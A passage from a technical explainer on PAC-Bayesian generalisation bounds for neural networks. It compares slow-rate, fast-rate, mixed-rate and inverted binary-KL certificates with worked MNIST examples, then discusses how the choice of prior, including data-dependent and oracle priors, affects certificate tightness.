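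The constants make the flatness theorem a poor way to compute certificates. C is always below 1/8, so the multiplier on KL/n is above 96, and a divergence of 300 nats on 30,000 examples adds more than 0.96 to the bound. S cannot exceed L̂, so the theorem inflates the training loss by at least a·h²·L̂. A fairer comparison than one at equal a is with a Catoni bound that sets A to 1 + a·h². That bound inflates the loss no more and has a far smaller multiplier on the divergence, so it is never worse. The theorem could still matter if someone proved it with much better constants. However, Yang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that posteriors trained by minimising a PAC-Bayesian bound are not flat in their sense. They attribute this to underfitting caused partly by the choice of prior.

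### Choosing the constant after seeing the data

An analyst must fix the parameter in Catoni's and McAllester's bounds in advance, as with λ in the linear slow-rate proof, and a bad guess makes the bound much looser. In the example with a training loss of 0.02 and 300 nats, the non-linear bound is 0.047 at c = 1 and 0.126 at c = 0.1.

The simplest remedy is a union bound. McAllester's version fixes a list of k candidate values before seeing the data and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). The analyst may then use the best value on the list. Ten candidates add 2.3 nats, which raises K by 0.00008 at 30,000 examples. Catoni uses an infinite list in which the product c·n is a power of a fixed number. The j-th power, counting from zero, gets a share 1/((j + 1)(j + 2)) of δ. With powers of 2 and n = 30,000, the candidate nearest c = 1 adds 5.6 nats.

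The λ bound needs no list, and its derivation makes clear why. Thiemann and colleagues begin with the binary-KL bound, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ the divergence between two coin flips with means L̂ and L is at most K, with ln(2√n/δ) in K. When L is larger than L̂, that divergence is at least (L − L̂)²/(2L), so

L − L̂ ≤ √(2·L·K).

For any λ > 0, the square root is at most λ·L/2 + K/λ. Substituting this and solving for L gives the constants in the table. The only probabilistic step is the binary-KL bound, which is applied before λ is introduced. The remaining algebra holds for all λ, so λ may depend on the data, the posterior and the certificate itself.

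The best choice is

λ = 2 / (√(2·L̂/K + 1) + 1).

In the running example, where the larger logarithm raises K to 0.0103, this λ is 0.62 and the bound is 0.053, compared with 0.061 at λ = 1. Substituting the best λ back removes it from the formula:

L ≤ L̂ + K + √(2·L̂·K + K²).

Rivasplata and colleagues published this bound in 2019. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call it a mixed-rate bound because it contains both K and a square root. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) refines it by, in effect, replacing K with (1 − L̂)·K throughout, which tightens the bound most when the training loss is large.

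Catoni's bound also follows from the binary-KL bound. The coin-flip divergence between L̂ and L is at least

−c·L̂ − ln(1 − (1 − e^(−c))·L)

for every c > 0, and when L exceeds L̂, some c makes the two equal. If the divergence is at most K, Catoni's inequality therefore holds for all c at once. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this to show that their uniform version, with c at its best value, is equivalent to the binary-KL bound. The cost of uniformity is a logarithm of at most ln(2 + √(2n)), or 5.5 nats at 30,000 examples. In the running example the uniform bound is 0.0470 at its best c of about 0.87, while Catoni's original with c = 1 gives 0.0469. The guess of c = 1 happens to be a good one here, and uniformity costs almost nothing.

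### What "fast" means

A fast-rate bound depends on K, whereas a slow-rate bound depends on √K. The fast-rate term does not necessarily shrink as 1/n, because the divergence inside K usually grows with n. If the divergence grows like √n, the fast-rate term shrinks only as 1/√n, which is usually called the slow rate, and the slow-rate term shrinks as n^(-1/4).

Catoni gives a case where the divergence grows slowly with n. For the Gibbs posterior, the divergence plus c·n times the excess training loss (the posterior's loss above the best attainable) is at most d·ln(e·c·n/d) nats. The "empirical dimension" d measures how slowly the posterior's training loss approaches the minimum as c·n increases. If d stays at 300 and c = 1, going from 30,000 to 120,000 examples raises this ceiling from about 1,680 to 2,100 nats. The complexity per example then falls by a factor of 3.2, close to the factor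 of 4 that a true 1/n rate would give. This depends on d staying constant, which is a property of the network, the prior and the data that the theorem does not guarantee.

Even with a constant divergence, the gap between the bound and A·L̂ shrinks as 1/n, but the gap between the bound and L̂ does not. Yang and colleagues call Catoni's bound fast because the multiplier on the divergence falls as 1/n. They add that a well-trained posterior usually has a small training loss, so the divergence dominates. For a network that keeps a training loss of 10%, the inflated training loss A·L̂ dominates instead.

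Papers differ in what they call fast-rate. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) uses the term for a binary-KL bound, and states its 1/n scaling only for a training error of zero. That usage fits the result of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, since the binary-KL bound is Catoni's with the best c. But by the mixed-rate formula, once the training loss L̂ is well above K, the gap between the bound and L̂ behaves like √(2·L̂·K).

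In much of statistics, "fast" describes the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained predictor is than the best one available. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) derives a slow bound of order 1/√n from a bounded and Lipschitz loss (one that changes at a limited rate), and a fast bound of order 1/n that also needs a variance assumption. This assumption limits the average squared excess loss to a constant times the average excess loss, so the loss of a nearly optimal predictor rarely differs much from that of the best one. Alquier proves PAC-Bayesian results of this type under the similar Bernstein condition, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) contrasts one of them with McAllester's 1/√n gap. The condition concerns the unknown distribution of the data, so nobody can confirm it from the training set. Catoni's bound makes no such assumption,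 and an analyst can compute its right-hand side or, for a large network, estimate it by sampling weights from Q.

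## Choosing between the two forms

The slow-rate and fast-rate bounds both simplify the binary-KL bound to give a closed formula for L. The binary-KL bound has no such formula, but a computer can solve it almost instantly, and the solution is never above either simplified bound that uses the same K. The choice between the two forms therefore matters only when someone needs a formula, and it then depends mainly on whether the certificate is above or below 1/4.

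### The binary-KL bound

Take two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The KL divergence between one flip of each is

kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when p = q and grows as q moves away from p. The lower-case kl compares two numbers, while KL(Q‖P) compares two distributions over weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, and for every posterior Q at once,

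kl(L̂‖L) ≤ K, with K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Langford and Seeger proved the first version in 2001, and the logarithm is Maurer's.

The proof follows the slow-rate proof but replaces the squared gap with φ(w) = n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)). For a network fixed in advance, the average of exp(φ) over data sets is at most 2√n. We average this bound over the prior, then apply Markov's inequality and the change of measure to show that the posterior average of kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) is at most K. Since kl is jointly convex, Jensen's inequality implies that kl(L̂‖L) is at most that average.

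Other functions would work in place of kl. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present the main bounds as instances of a theorem by Bégin and colleagues, which accepts any convex function of L̂ and L and adds the logarithm of its average exponential to the complexity. A multiple of the squared difference gives the slow-rate bound, and another choice gives Catoni's. Guedj (2025), in *On generalisation and learning*, calls these functions comparators and cites a 2021 result of Foong and colleagues that the binary KL is the best one for bounded losses, up to a logarithmic term. No comparator can give a certificate below the one that kl gives when ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2√n/δ). At 60,000 examples the two logarithms differ by 6.2 nats, or 0.0001 in K, so a better comparator could barely improve the certificate.

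### Inverting the bound

The certificate is the largest L for which kl(L̂‖L) ≤ K. Above L̂, kl(L̂‖L) increases with L, so bisection finds the crossing point. In the running example, the training loss is 0.02 and the divergence is 300 nats on 30,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, which makes K 0.0103. The search starts with the interval from 0.02 to 1. At the midpoint, 0.51, kl is far above K, so 0.51 becomes the new upper end. The next midpoints, 0.265, 0.143, 0.081 and 0.051, are also too high. At 0.035, kl is 0.0041, which is below K, so 0.035 becomes the lower end. After twenty halvings the interval is narrower than one millionth, and the answer is 0.0470. Code should return the upper end of the final interval, because the lower end is slightly too low to be a valid bound.

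Newton's method is faster, and Zakerinia and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy used it instead. Each step takes the amount by which kl exceeds K at the current guess, divides it by the slope of kl there, and subtracts the result from the guess. Because kl is convex in L, a search that starts above the answer stays above it, so every intermediate value is a valid certificate. The slow-rate bound is a convenient starting point if it is below 1.

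### Where the two forms come from

The slope of kl(p‖q) in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so for q above p

kl(p‖q) = the integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t(1 − t)) dt.

The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a coin flip with mean t. Each simplified bound replaces this variance with something larger and easier to integrate, which lowers the estimate of kl and so raises the certificate.

The variance of a coin flip is at most 1/4. Substituting 1/4 for the variance in kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2·variance) gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)². Solving 2(L − L̂)² ≤ K then gives the slow-rate bound L ≤ L̂ + √(K/2), whose proof assumes a variance of 1/4 for every network.

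The variance is also at most t, and t is at most q over the range of the integral. Putting q in the denominator gives the refined Pinsker inequality,

kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q).

Solving (L − L̂)² ≤ 2·L·K as a quadratic in √L gives what Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound:

L ≤ ( √(L̂ + K/2) + √(K/2) )².

Multiplying this out gives L̂ + K + √(2·L̂·K + K²), which is also the value of the λ bound at its best λ. The quadratic bound is therefore the fast-rate bound with its constants already tuned.

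The two replacements, 1/4 and q, are equal when q = 1/4, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues put the crossover at a population loss of 1/4, with the refined inequality tighter below it. The population loss is unknown, but computing either certificate is enough to know which is smaller. Both always fall on the same side of 1/4, and the quadratic certificate is smaller than the slow-rate one when they are below 1/4 and larger when they are above it.

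The two bounds cross where the slow-rate bound equals 1/4, which gives K = 2(1/4 − L̂)². The table lists this crossover for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Training loss | K at the crossover | Divergence at the crossover (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7,490 |
| 0.02 | 0.106 | 6,340 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 4,790 |
| 0.10 | 0.045 | 2,690 |
| 0.20 | 0.005 | 290 |

When the training loss is below 0.25, the quadratic bound is lower for smaller divergences and the slow-rate bound is lower for larger ones. At a training loss of 0.25 or more, the slow-rate bound is always lower.

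In one of the first section's examples, with a training loss of 0.10 and K = 0.02, the slow-rate bound was 0.20 and the fast-rate bound, with λ fixed at 1, was 0.24. Tuning λ to its best value lowers the fast-rate bound to 0.186, below the slow-rate bound, as expected for certificates below the crossover at 1/4.

### A network with no training errors

When L̂ = 0, kl(0‖L) = −ln(1 − L), so inverting the kl bound gives L ≤ 1 − exp(−K). Catoni's bound approaches the same value as c goes to infinity. The quadratic bound gives L ≤ 2K, and the slow-rate bound gives L ≤ √(K/2).

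For a divergence of 300 nats on 30,000 examples, inversion gives 0.0102, the quadratic bound 0.0206 and the slow-rate bound 0.0717. The quadratic bound is about twice the inversion result because the refined inequality uses q in the denominator over the whole integral, although t runs from 0 to q, and this halves the estimate of kl.

The bounds differ more in how many examples they need. If the divergence stays at 300 nats and the training error is zero, a 2% certificate requires about 15,300 examples with inversion, 30,900 with the quadratic bound and 388,000 with the slow-rate bound.

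### Two published certificates

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list the training error and divergence of the networks they trained on MNIST, so readers can evaluate other bounds on the same networks. Two of their fully connected networks, both trained by minimising the quadratic bound, are useful to compare. The first started from a data-free prior and the second from a prior fitted on half the training images. Both certificates use δ = 0.025.

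For the first, n is 60,000, the training error is 0.0951 and the divergence is 0.1383 nats per example. The logarithmic term adds 0.0002, so K is 0.1385. For the second, n is 30,000, the training error is 0.0204 and the divergence is 0.0010 nats per example, or about 30 nats in total. The logarithmic term adds 0.0003, so K is 0.0013.

| Bound | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-rate | 0.358 | 0.0461 |
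| Fast-rate, λ = 1 | 0.467 | 0.0434 |
| Fast-rate at the best λ (quadratic) | 0.447 | 0.0292 |
| Catoni, linear form at the best c | 0.360 | 0.0286 |
| Binary-KL, inverted | 0.315 | 0.0285 |

For the first network, the fast-rate quadratic bound is 0.09 worse than the slow-rate bound, even though the training error is below 10%, because K is so large that the certificate is above 1/4. Inversion improves on the slow-rate bound by 0.04 and on the quadratic bound by 0.13. The resulting certificate is still 0.22 above the training error. That gap comes from the divergence, so no formula can remove it, and only a better prior or a posterior closer to the prior would help.

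The order reverses for the second network. The slow-rate bound adds 0.026 to the training error, more than doubling it, while inversion adds 0.008. The quadratic bound is within 0.001 of inversion. Fixing λ at 1 loses most of this advantage over the slow-rate bound, because the bound then includes twice the training error, which is already 0.041.

Catoni's linear form does well in both columns. The best c satisfies e^c − 1 − c = K/L̂, which gives the bound L̂·e^c. Letting c depend on the data requires the uniform version by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. Its logarithm is slightly different, but these figures stay the same. The linear form is always at least as tight as the quadratic bound with the same K, because its constants are smaller at every setting. But c has to be found numerically, and solving the binary-KL bound itself takes the same effort.

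The recomputed value for the first network, 0.315, agrees with the published certificate of 0.3155. For the second, the recomputed value is 0.0285 and the published certificate is 0.0279, a difference too large to be explained by rounding in the inputs. Computing the logarithmic term with 60,000 examples instead of 30,000 gives 0.0280, which agrees within rounding. Readers can detect this minor discrepancy only because the paper lists L̂ and the divergence next to the certificate, which is a practice worth copying.

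The second network has a divergence of only 30 nats, so the logarithm makes up a quarter of K, and Catoni's original bound, whose logarithmic term is only ln(1/δ), could be tighter. A lucky choice of c = 0.32 before seeing the data would give 0.0278, which is 0.0007 lower than inversion, but a more ordinary choice of c = 1 would give 0.0337, which is 0.005 higher.

### Mixed-rate bounds and newer relaxations

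Tolstikhin and Seldin published an explicit relaxation in 2013 that is popular because it is easy to read:

L ≤ L̂ + 2K + √(2·L̂·K).

Splitting the root √(2·L̂·K + K²) in the quadratic bound into √(2·L̂·K) + K gives another mixed-rate bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that this bound is never tighter than the quadratic bound, since splitting a root can only increase its value. For the two MNIST networks, it gives 0.534 and 0.0304.

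*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* points out that other authors have described the Tolstikhin–Seldin bound as better or more refined than the slow-rate bound, when the order depends strongly on L̂ and K. The first network is a clear case, at 0.534 against 0.358. The same paper proves two tighter relaxations. One, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, removes a K:

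L ≤ L̂ + K + √(2·L̂·K).

This bound comes from the inequality kl(p‖q) ≥ q − √(2qp − p²), which drops the factor 1 − t from the variance t(1 − t) but treats the remaining t more carefully than the refined Pinsker inequality does. With no training errors it gives K, which is almost exactly the value from inverting the kl directly, while the quadratic bound gives 2K. It is never worse than the quadratic bound.

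The tighter refined Pinsker bound from the previous section replaces K with (1 − L̂)·K in the quadratic bound. Its proof keeps the factor 1 − t and bounds it by its largest value on the interval, 1 − p.

For the first MNIST network, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound gives 0.396 and the tighter refined Pinsker bound gives 0.419. Both improve on the quadratic bound but are looser than the slow-rate bound. For the second network, both give 0.0291.

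The paper also compares the explicit bounds for each pair of L̂ and K, and one of three is always the tightest. The slow-rate bound is tightest over the largest region. One of the two new bounds is tightest where L̂ and K are both small, and the other where L̂ is large. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is lower than the slow-rate bound when √K + √(2·L̂) is below 0.707. At a training loss of 2%, this holds for K up to 0.257, whereas the quadratic bound is lower than the slow-rate bound only for K up to 0.106.

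The size of each region is a poor guide to which bound is useful, because most of the map covers losses that would be unacceptable for a digit classifier. A well-trained network with a good prior falls in the small corner where the fast-rate bound is the better choice.

### Inversion as a choice of c

The previous section showed that Catoni's bound, in the version that holds for all c at once, equals the inverted binary-KL bound at the best c. Minimising over c is therefore a second way to compute the same certificate. Its practical advantage is that every c gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only loosen the result. Running both methods is also a quick way to check the code.

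The best value is

c = ln( L(1 − L̂) / (L̂(1 − L)) ),

where L is the certificate. It is 1.48 for the first MNIST network and 0.34 for the second. This c is also an exchange rate between training loss and complexity. The implicit-differentiation formula in the 2025 paper on tighter relaxations implies that a small change in the inputs moves the certificate by

( L(1 − L)/(L − L̂) ) · ( c·(change in L̂) + (change in K) ).

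For the first network, cutting the training error by one percentage point lowers the bound as much as cutting the divergence by about 890 nats. For the second, cutting the training error by a tenth of a point lowers the bound as much as cutting the divergence by about 10 nats. Both figures apply to small changes. Because the tradeoffs differ, no fixed pair of constants A and B suits both networks.

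### Two recent comparisons

Two papers have compared the forms on many trained networks, and both find inversion tightest.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that decide whether a prompt or a reply is safe. Its complexity term comes from the length of a compressed description of the fine-tuned weights, but it enters the same formulas. An appendix compares the main bound, the uniform Catoni bound at its best c, with four alternatives. Two slow-rate bounds that differ only in the logarithm are looser by about 0.015 on average, and the λ and quadratic bounds are looser by about 0.069. The paper leaves out the inverted binary-KL bound because its values are numerically the same as the main bound's.

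On these judges, the slow-rate form is much tighter than the tuned fast-rate form. Lamb and colleagues attribute the looseness of the λ and quadratic bounds to a penalty that scales as √(KL/n). This can't be the whole explanation, because the slow-rate bounds have the same scaling and are much tighter. A more likely cause is that the fast-rate form is looser when the certificate exceeds 1/4. Their smallest benchmark has 792 examples, so even an 80-bit description makes K about 0.09, and any training error above 4% then puts the certificate over 1/4. The averages are a poor guide for a network with a certificate of 3%, where the fast-rate form would be tighter.

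Zakerinia and colleagues train networks on several related tasks at once and certify the average error across tasks with both a slow-rate bound and an inverted binary-KL bound. They list each result separately, which allows a closer comparison.

| Setting | Training error | Slow-rate | Inverted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 0.101 | 0.230 | 0.196 | 0.034 |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 0.066 | 0.404 | 0.350 | 0.054 |
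| Folktables (census data) | 0.272 | 0.394 | 0.388 | 0.006 |
| Product reviews | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 subsets, convolutional network | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 subsets, vision transformer | 0.106 | 0.319 | 0.280 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 subsets, convolutional network | 0.627 | 0.869 | 0.830 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 subsets, vision transformer | 0.274 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.007 |

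Inversion gives a smaller certificate in all eight settings, by 0.025 on average, even though the slow-rate bound here has the smaller logarithm, ln(1/δ). The gain is tiny when the training error and the certificate lie on either side of one half, or close to it, as in the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, because the variance t(1 − t) is then close to 1/4 and Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight. The gain is larger when both numbers are well below one half or, as in the CIFAR-100 convolutional network, well above it.

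The paper does not evaluate the quadratic bound, but it can be computed from the paper's code lengths at δ = 0.05. For shuffled pixels the quadratic bound is about 0.222, between the slow-rate bound and inversion. For permuted labels it is about 0.580, far above the slow-rate bound's 0.404. Both settings use the same digits, network architecture and number of examples, but permuted labels need a description about seven times as long, which raises the certificate from below 1/4 to above it. Zakerinia and colleagues similarly observe that the closed-form approximation of an earlier fast-rate bound by Guan and Lu can be worse than the slow-rate bound when the training error is not small.

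### Which bound to use

Inverting the binary-KL bound is the better choice for reporting a certificate, because the result is never looser than any relaxation of the bound and needs only the same two inputs, L̂ and K. The relaxations all hold on every data set where the binary-KL bound holds, so an analyst may compute several and keep the smallest without adjusting δ.

A formula is useful for quick estimates and for seeing how a guarantee changes with n or the divergence. It is also a convenient training objective, although the derivative above makes it possible to train on the inverted bound directly. If a formula is necessary, the slow-rate bound is the better choice when the certificate will be above 1/4, and the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound or a fast-rate bound with a tuned constant is better when it will be below.

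## Choosing the prior

For the MNIST network with a data-free prior in the previous section, the KL divergence accounted for almost all of the gap between the training error and the certificate. Large divergences are common because training fits the weights closely to the data, so the divergence is small only if the prior roughly predicts where training will end. Dziugaite and colleagues call this a significant statistical barrier to tight bounds. Any prior chosen without the examples used to compute the bound gives a valid certificate, so a bad choice makes the certificate loose but not wrong.

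### The divergence between two Gaussians

Suppose the prior gives a weight mean a and standard deviation s, and training changes these to b and σ. That weight contributes

ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (b − a)²)/(2s²) − 1/2

nats. If training leaves the spread alone, so that s = σ, everything cancels except the movement of the means, and the sum over all weights is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w_Q − w_P‖² / (2σ²),

where w_Q and w_P are the vectors of posterior and prior means.

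In a hypothetical network with 431,080 weights, the mean squared change per weight during training is 10⁻⁵, so a typical weight moves by about 0.003. The squared distance between the initial and trained weight vectors is 4.31. With σ = 0.03, the divergence is 4.31/0.0018, or about 2,390 nats, which is 0.08 per example when n = 30,000. Doubling σ to 0.06 cuts the divergence to a quarter, about 600 nats or 0.02 per example.

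With a training loss of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, doubling σ lowers the slow-rate bound from 0.220 to 0.121 and the fast-rate bound with λ = 1 from 0.200 to 0.081. This assumes the training loss stays at 0.02, but more noise in the weights usually raises it, so σ cannot grow indefinitely. Dziugaite and colleagues tried twelve prior variances between 3·10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², and a union bound over that many priors adds a negligible ln 12, about 2.5 nats.

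A better prior lowers the two bounds by different amounts. At λ = 1, reducing K slightly lowers the fast-rate bound by 2 per unit of K, and the slow-rate bound by 1/√(8K) per unit. These slopes are equal at K = 1/32, or about 0.031. The reduction lowers the fast-rate bound more when K is above this value, and the slow-rate bound more when K is below it.

### Random initialisation

The simplest prior is centered at the random weights from which training starts, as in Dziugaite and Roy (2017). The divergence then depends on how far the weights move during training, not on their starting values. This prior uses no data, so all n examples can enter the bound.

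A randomly initialised network is a poor classifier, so the posterior has to move far from a prior centred on one. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.891 for such a prior on MNIST, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits. Training the posterior by minimising the quadratic bound gave a certificate of 0.321 and a test error of 0.220, while ordinary training of the same kind of network gave a test error of 0.022. The prior led to both a loose certificate and a poor network because the training objective penalised moving away from it.

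A prior centred at zero can also fail to distinguish easy data sets from harder ones. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, computed a PAC-Bayesian complexity measure relative to the origin for a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network. Its values were nearly identical on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10 data set of colour photographs, although the test errors differed clearly. Zhang and Louis ranked the data sets correctly with a bound that puts the prior on the functions a network computes instead of on its weights. This bound uses the probability that random weights fit the training set, which they estimate by treating the network as a Gaussian process. That approximation cannot capture how real networks learn features.

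The slow-rate form suits random initialisation better, because K is usually large and the certificate usually exceeds 1/4, as it did for the data-free network in the previous section.

### A prior trained on part of the data

The analyst can instead split the training set in two and train the prior on the first part. The analyst may train the posterior on all the examples but must compute the bound's L̂ and n from the second part only. The theorem still applies because the prior does not depend on the examples in the second part. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to Ambroladze and colleagues (2007).

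The prior is now close to a good network, so the divergence shrinks, but so does n. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues varied the share of data used to train the prior on six data sets. The table shows their results for MNIST and for Spambase, a much smaller collection of emails, with δ = 0.025.

| Share of data for the prior | MNIST: examples left | MNIST: certificate | MNIST: test error | Spambase: examples left | Spambase: certificate | Spambase: test error |
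|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 0.321 | 0.220 | 3,680 | 0.485 | 0.406 |
| 10% | 54,000 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 3,312 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| 25% | 45,000 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 2,760 | 0.197 | 0.133 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 1,840 | 0.127 | 0.065 |
| 75% | 15,000 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 920 | 0.144 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 6,000 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 368 | 0.182 | 0.062 |

On MNIST, training the prior on 10% of the data cuts the certificate by three quarters, and the certificate keeps improving as that share rises to 90%. On Spambase, the certificate is best at 50%. Much of the difference comes from the logarithm in K, which matters more when fewer examples are left for the bound. Even if the posterior equalled the prior, K on Spambase would be 0.0044 with the 1,840 examples left at 50%, and 0.020 with the 368 left at 90%. On MNIST, 6,000 images are left at 90%, and K would be only 0.0015.

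The prior also has to generalise to the second part of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held back 5% of the prior's data to choose the best version of the prior, which improved the certificate on four of the six data sets. In an experiment with only a quarter of the MNIST training images, they used 10% of these for the prior. The certificate was 0.110 with ordinary training of the prior and 0.065 with mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images.

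*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that priors on weights give certificates above 100% for overparameterised networks, and places the prior on the data space instead. The problem comes from generic priors. With a data-dependent prior on MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the same divergence, 0.0002 nats per example, for networks with 16,100 and 2.4 million weights. The larger network had a lower certificate, 0.029 compared with 0.071, because it was more accurate.

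A split can also improve the certificate very little. In experiments from *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a split reduced the divergence per example on MNIST from 0.023 to 0.0008, but the training loss rose from 0.343 to 0.376, so the certificate improved only from 0.457 to 0.408. On Fashion-MNIST, the certificate improved from 0.464 to 0.440.

Wu and colleagues object that a split also discards what the first part of the data reveals about the prior's own accuracy. Their remedy writes the posterior's loss as

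L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γ·L(P) ] + γ·L(P),

with γ usually below 1. The prior P is itself a posterior relative to an earlier, data-free prior, so an ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound on L(P) can use all n examples. Only the bracket needs the split, and it is easier to bound because the two losses tend to rise and fall together. The analyst can apply the same step again to L(P), with a still smaller first part. Wu and colleagues report that this clearly outperforms earlier methods. Hellström and Durisi avoid a fixed split in another way, by averaging the prior over the subsets that could have been used for training.

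A data-dependent prior helps the fast-rate form more than the slow-rate form. Of the two MNIST networks in the previous section, the one with a prior fitted on half the images had a slow-rate bound 0.31 lower and a quadratic bound 0.42 lower than the one with a data-free prior. The reasons are its smaller divergence and its lower training error, which the fast-rate form multiplies by a constant above 1. How much of the improvement is due to the bound is disputed, because Picard-Weibel and colleagues get a lower guarantee on every data set they list by testing the prior's mean on the held-back examples.

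### The oracle prior

Suppose an analyst knew the distribution that produces the data. Langford and Blum showed in 2003 which prior would then be best on average. For a fixed training procedure, it is the average of the posteriors that the procedure would produce over all possible training sets, P* = E[Q(S)]. Dziugaite and colleagues call it the oracle prior. For any other prior P,

E[KL(Q(S)‖P)] = E[KL(Q(S)‖P*)] + KL(P*‖P),

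and the last term is never negative. P* does not depend on the particular sample, so it is a legitimate prior, but nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution. With P* as the prior, the expected divergence equals the mutual information I(W;S), which measures in nats how much the trained weights W reveal about the training set S.

P* is therefore the best prior for McAllester's linear bound when all n examples enter the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues proved that leaving some examples out can do better. Let the prior be the average posterior given the first m examples, S_J, and evaluate the bound on the other n − m. In expectation the bound is tighter than with P* when

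I(W;S)/n − I(W;S|S_J)/(n − m) > 2(1 − β)·B + (ln(1/δ)/n)·m/(n − m).

Here β is the bound's parameter and B is the expected training loss on the remaining examples minus the expected loss on all n examples. (The printed proposition has n − m in place of the first n in the last term, but its proof gives the version here.) The left side is positive exactly when the first m examples contribute more than their share, m/n, of the information in the weights. If every example influenced the weights equally, splitting the data would only leave fewer examples for the bound.

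Their example is a linear classifier with 100 training examples. Each example has a random label of +1 or −1, a signal that agrees with the label, and 1,000 noise coordinates. The algorithm passes through the data once. At step t it multiplies the example by its label and by 1/t and adds the result to the weights. After the last step it adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights. The step sizes shrink so quickly that the first example contributes 61% of the variance of the noise accumulated from the examples, and the first 24 contribute 98%.

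With the oracle prior, the expected divergence is about 50 nats. The linear bound, even with the best β, is at least twice the complexity per example, 2·(50 + 3)/100 = 1.06, and is therefore vacuous. Once the prior takes the first 24 examples into account, the expected divergence is about 1 nat, and Dziugaite and colleagues obtain a bound of approximately 0.15 from the remaining 76. (They print a final noise variance of 4, but their formulas give the vacuous value and the optimum at 24 only with a variance of 1.)

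By the same calculation, the slow-rate bound would fall from about 0.53, which is worse than guessing between two labels, to about 0.21. The fast-rate bound improves more here too. The example is artificial, and its step sizes were chosen to make the early examples matter. Early training may or may not have a similar influence in an ordinary network.

### Experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Dziugaite and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network with 837,610 weights, trained on MNIST, and on a version of the convolutional network LeNet-5 with 431,080 weights, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. They first trained each network on all 60,000 images with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one small batch at a time, until the training error fell below a chosen level. The posterior was a Gaussian centered on the final weights.

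The prior's mean was the weights from a second run of the same algorithm, which started from the same initial weights but used only the first fraction α of the images, in the same order. The two runs were identical until the run on all the images moved on to new ones. The prior and posterior had the same variance. The bound was computed on only the remaining images, with δ = 0.05. The best setting was repeated 50 times with different initial weights and data orders.

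For all three combinations, the best certificate came from an α above zero. The best certificate on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound (Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The earlier bound used a data-free prior and also applied to a compressed network, so the change of prior may not explain the whole difference. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists the result of Dziugaite and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST as 38%. Certificates were looser when the first run stopped at a lower training error, probably because late training moves the weights in ways that cannot be predicted from the prior run.

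They also approximated the oracle prior by filling in the missing part of the second run with fresh images from outside the training set. These images brought the prior closer to the final weights when α was small. By α = 0.4 the prefix alone did as well, which suggests that knowing the distribution adds little once the prior has been trained on enough of the training set. They then gave each weight its own best possible prior variance, which makes the bound invalid but shows how much a better choice of variance could help. It helped substantially at α = 0 and hardly at all at the best α, so the prior's mean matters more than its variance.

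In a separate experiment, they trained the posterior by minimising a bound directly. With the fully connected network on MNIST and a randomly initialised prior, the average certificate was 0.303 and the test error 0.116. When they used 70% of the images to choose the prior, the certificate was 0.031 and the test error 0.022. They could not reproduce the certificate of 0.023 that Rivasplata and colleagues reported in 2019 for the same architecture with a data-free prior.

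Each of these certificates is the smaller of the slow-rate and quadratic bounds. The slow-rate bound is smaller above 1/4 and the quadratic bound is smaller below it, so 0.303 and 38% come from the slow-rate bound, and 0.031 and 11% from the quadratic bound. If the training losses in the direct experiment were equal to the test errors, the slow-rate bound alone would have fallen from 0.303 to about 0.048, and the quadratic bound from about 0.331 to 0.031.

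### Differentially private priors

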